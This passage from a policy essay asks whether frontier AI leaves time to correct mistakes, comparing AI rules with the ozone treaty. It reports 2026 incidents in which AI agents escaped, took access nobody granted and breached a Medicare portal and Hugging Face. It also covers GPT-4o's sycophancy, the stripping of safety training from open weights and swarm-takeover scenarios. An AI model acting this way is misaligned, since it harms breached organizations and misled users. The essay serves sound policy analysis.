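The weakness of this argument is that the pledge applied only when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. In that situation its model might be about as dangerous as the rival's, so *k* would be close to 1, and a pause would reduce harm even if most users switched. But the example leaves out a point in Anthropic's favor. A careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over laws and industry standards, and that loss is hard to quantify.

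Transformer, a publication about AI, headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". The headline proved premature, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within months. But they paused after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, whereas the old pledge was supposed to apply before any harm occurred.

Competition seems to have driven the change more than evidence about risk. The new condition depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors rather than on how dangerous its models are. When biologists relaxed the rules on gene splicing, they could point to volunteers who had swallowed the bacteria and stayed well. Anthropic had no comparable evidence of safety, and Mythos Preview's success in AISI's simulated attack and the breaches of real organizations soon suggested that the risk was serious.

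The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish Risk Reports, parts of which METR has since reviewed, so outsiders can check more than before. But a company can publish an accurate report on a danger and still go ahead. California's law has the same gap. It requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its safety framework, but does not say what counts as a good one, so a company could cite its competitors.

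### Revisions that bind competitors

The changes to AI safeguards in 2026 worked very differently from the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

| Revision | Who decided | On what grounds | Did it bind competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster CFC cuts, 1990 and 1992 | The parties to the treaty | Scientific reviews held on a schedule | Yes, all parties |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Agents had escaped | No |
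| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal tests | No |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Anthropic | Followed breaches during its own tests | No |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Anthropic | Mainly competition | No |

The companies acted much faster than the ozone treaty's procedure, which takes months or years. OpenAI tightened its precautions within days of the September escape. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly, and any developer with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra remained free to release it.

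Companies sometimes adopt the same precaution without a common rule. Anthropic began to limit its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction. But both had suffered embarrassing breaches, and a competitor that had not would have had less reason to do the same.

From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence each year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's AI law. The required review does not cover the definition of an incident or the safeguards. New York's review is broader, since the new office can recommend any change to the law, but its first report is not due until 2028. In both states, the legislature would still have to pass any change. The parties to the ozone treaty avoided this delay by agreeing in advance that a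 tighter limit would take effect without ratification.

They could also detect cheating, because scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air regardless of what governments reported. Regulators have no independent way to measure what agents do inside a company's training runs. Even the owner of the Medicare portal had not noticed the break-in, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

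## Whether frontier AI leaves time to correct mistakes

The Medicare breach did little damage, and Services Australia confirmed the flaw within days of OpenAI's email. If every AI mistake were like that one, developers could safely work by trial and error. For frontier AI in general, the method depends on four premises:

1. People would survive a serious error and be able to correct it.
2. They would see the error before the model was in wide use.
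3. Rules can change as fast as the models' abilities do.
4. Governments or agreements can hold competitors to the same pace.

### One attempt or many

OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment" assumes the first premise. The company releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that releasing less powerful versions first would minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. According to *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap but now expects a continuous series of improvements, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one.

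Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, think the decisive attempt allows no second try. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers do not write an AI's goals. They train it until it behaves well, and it may end up with goals they did not intend.
2. While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, developers can study its failures and correct them.
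3. An AI far more intelligent than people would have options that no earlier AI had. Good behavior in earlier tests is weak evidence of how it would use them.
4. The developers' methods must therefore work the first time they meet such an AI. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to improve them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. They want governments to stop the work worldwide. In the earlier two-period example, a trial at 5 percent of full scale caused only 5 percent of the loss. If even the smallest trial could cause the whole loss, running one would give no protection, however well it detected the hazard.

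Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the third step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They expect people to withhold power from an AI until it has proved reliable in less important work. They consider catastrophe caused by an AI's own goals the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and would rather prepare society to absorb accidents and misuse, much as Wildavsky recommended. They also warn that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure.

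The events of 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, which counts against the assumption that people decide how much power an AI has. But the damage was small, and the company could learn from it. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, so lessons from one model do not always carry over to the next, although OpenAI discovered the worse behavior before release.

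Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position in between. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The world would survive that, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing. On this account, the first premise is true today but may not remain so.

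Amodei believes that slowing down by even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had asserted without argument that careful work and moderate caution would make the risk acceptable.

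### What a trial reveals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers found its behavior slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

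Iterative deployment worked here in that OpenAI noticed the error and corrected it quickly. But the company recognized how serious the error was only after the update was in wide use, so the case counts against the second premise. Flattery is also easier to notice than an error that an agent conceals.

AI can also cause harm without being released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing research inside the company. A developer that waits for problems to appear among its customers may miss harm from its own testing and research.

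Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to notice the mistakes. But one of their own examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the medical records software company Epic sold to hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases they studied.

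A model also has to be capable enough for developers to learn about later dangers from it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying those problems in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks developers can learn a lot from today's models.

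Koh and Sanguanmoo, the economists who modeled technology speed limits, wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause "seems premature" in hindsight. They reasoned that people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had caused no significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows for side effects that appear only after long use at a large scale. Neither a short trial with many users nor a long trial with few would reveal these.

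### Four years of doublings

American regulators banned most CFC aerosols about four years after Molina and Rowland published their theory. That delay was tolerable partly because the hazard changed slowly. At 7 percent annual growth, a rate the National Research Council considered in its forecasts, CFC production would have risen by 31 percent in four years.

AI's abilities have grown much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. METR's longer record, beginning in 2019, shows it doubling about every seven. If a rule takes *T* months to take effect and task length doubles every *D* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in that time.

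| Delay | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty's adjustments, from formal notice to binding effect | 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| US aerosol ban, from published theory to rule | 48 | 4,096 times | 116 times |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | About 55,000 times | 512 times |

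These figures illustrate the scale of the problem and are not forecasts. Starting from tasks that take a person 16 hours, 12 doublings would reach tasks that take about 33 years of full-time work, and nobody has tested a model on tasks that long. The two doubling times also give task lengths that differ by a factor of 35 after four years. A model that can do tasks 4,096 times as long would not necessarily be 4,096 times as dangerous.

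There are several reasons to expect slower progress:

- METR's figures come mostly from software tasks, and models do far worse at some other work.
- Developers have been using four to five times as much training computation each year. Four more years at that rate would take 256 to 625 times as much as now, and they may run short of chips, electricity or money first.
- AI may not speed up its own development as much as Amodei fears. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but consider its effect on capabilities less clear.
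- New abilities take time to change how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown since, but factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity.

Slow adoption gives regulators more time to deal with harms that depend on wide use, such as bad medical advice, but no extra time to prevent an attack by AI agents during a developer's own tests.

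Under the formula, slowing AI can also substitute for writing rules faster. If the government takes two years to write a rule, a four-month doubling time would mean 64-fold growth before the rule is ready. Growth would be eightfold if the government wrote the rule in one year, or if it still took two years but developers took eight months for each doubling.

Under Amodei's proposal to slow AI, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He compared the wait to a reactor's control rod, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), and would let regulators extend it.

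Suppose each doubling comes from one new model, each model takes four months to build with the help of the last one, and all such work stops during the wait. A 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about seven, and cut four years' growth from 4,096-fold to about 116-fold. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would cut growth over the same period only to about 1,700-fold. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because developers could keep working with their older models.

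Governments could also write rules faster. California's AI law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, although he had vetoed another AI safety bill the year before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), but Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need votes from the other party. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

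### Taking a model back

AI companies can correct mistakes faster than legislatures can, as long as the companies still control the model. Frontier AI has large units, heavy investment and special infrastructure, which are three of Collingridge's four features of a technology that is hard to correct. It mostly lacks the fourth, a long lead time, because developers can produce a new model in months. A data center can also run a different model the next day, whereas the owner of a badly designed reactor is stuck with it.

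A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours because it runs on computers the developer controls. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully replace the flattering version of GPT-4o. Withdrawal stops further use but does not undo what the model has already done, such as installing harmful software on other people's machines.

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's later models for less than $200.

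Open weights let outsiders study the model, and users do not depend on a company that might cut them off. Hugging Face's staff could turn to an open model when commercial ones would not help them investigate the July attack. For most models these benefits may well outweigh the danger. But nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so it needs stronger evidence of safety than a hosted release does.

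Open-weight models, which are freely available, also limit how long restricting a hosted model is useful. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If the gap is still similar, withholding a dangerous ability gives defenders a few months to prepare before an open-weight model has it.

Hosted models become harder to withdraw as people come to rely on them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Those users mostly missed a familiar product, whereas a hospital or bank that had built its work around a model would have a much stronger case against losing it, even if the model had turned out to be dangerous. Customers can reduce this dependence by arranging in advance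 to have a second supplier or an older version ready.

### Holding competitors to one pace

Amodei argues that even if most companies act safely, a single company that breaks the rules can endanger the public, as it could in aviation or medicine (NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026)). The fourth premise looks more plausible for AI than for many industries, because only a few companies build frontier models and several of their leaders say they want to slow down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI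 slowdown*.

But these leaders do not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model from release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

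The US government refuses to slow AI development. President Trump said in September that he would "never stifle" AI and that there is no second place in the race with China (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). He also argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*).

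David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they already had a selfish reason to do so because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. He also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would handicap newer rivals.

Sacks is right that a company can act alone. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says no security breach prompted the decision. His suspicion about rivals is also reasonable, because small companies find it harder to pay for audits and evaluators. But a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the largest losses. Criminal law usually acts after the harm, which would be too late to correct the worst errors.

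The administration has instead obtained voluntary promises from six companies. The accord they signed in September calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. If the companies keep these promises, outsiders will know more about how they work, but none of the promises limits how fast a company may develop its models.

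China makes the fourth premise even harder to satisfy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States, so he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. A slowdown on those terms can last only as long as the American lead. Trump said in November that he and President Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details (Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026)). The Institute for Progress recommends using the two governments' talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Without verification, each side would have to trust the other's reports, which would not have exposed the illegal CFC-11.

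### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that people could establish in the next few years.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How fast are AI's abilities growing? | Longer test tasks, including work other than software |
| Do lessons from one model hold for the next? | Developers' published predictions of how the next model will behave, checked against the results |
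| Do tests catch problems before anyone is exposed? | A count of how many reported incidents earlier tests had revealed |
| Could a swarm of agents take over much of the internet? | Trials on isolated, simulated networks with active defenders |
| Can rivals verify a slowdown? | Practice inspections of data centers |

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares is also empirical, but nobody can fully test it safely, because that would require building the system they fear, just as a full test of mirror bacteria would require making the bacteria. Successes with weaker AIs are compatible with their argument, because they expect the failure to come later. Experiments on weaker models can still make the claim more or less plausible, and governments will have to decide on that evidence.

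Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose powerful AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. The delay would still reduce expected deaths if it lowered the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. Some disagreements about such a delay are factual. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a year is far too little, while Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that such a risk exists.

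But people may also reject the calculation. A patient who would die during the delay has reason to object to being sacrificed for a small reduction in a larger risk. Others think no company may impose even a tiny chance of extinction on people who never agreed to it. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, would give up its benefits. Trump puts more weight on the danger of losing to China. With better measurements, each of them could see what he would probably lose by his choice, but he would still have to decide how much risk to accept.
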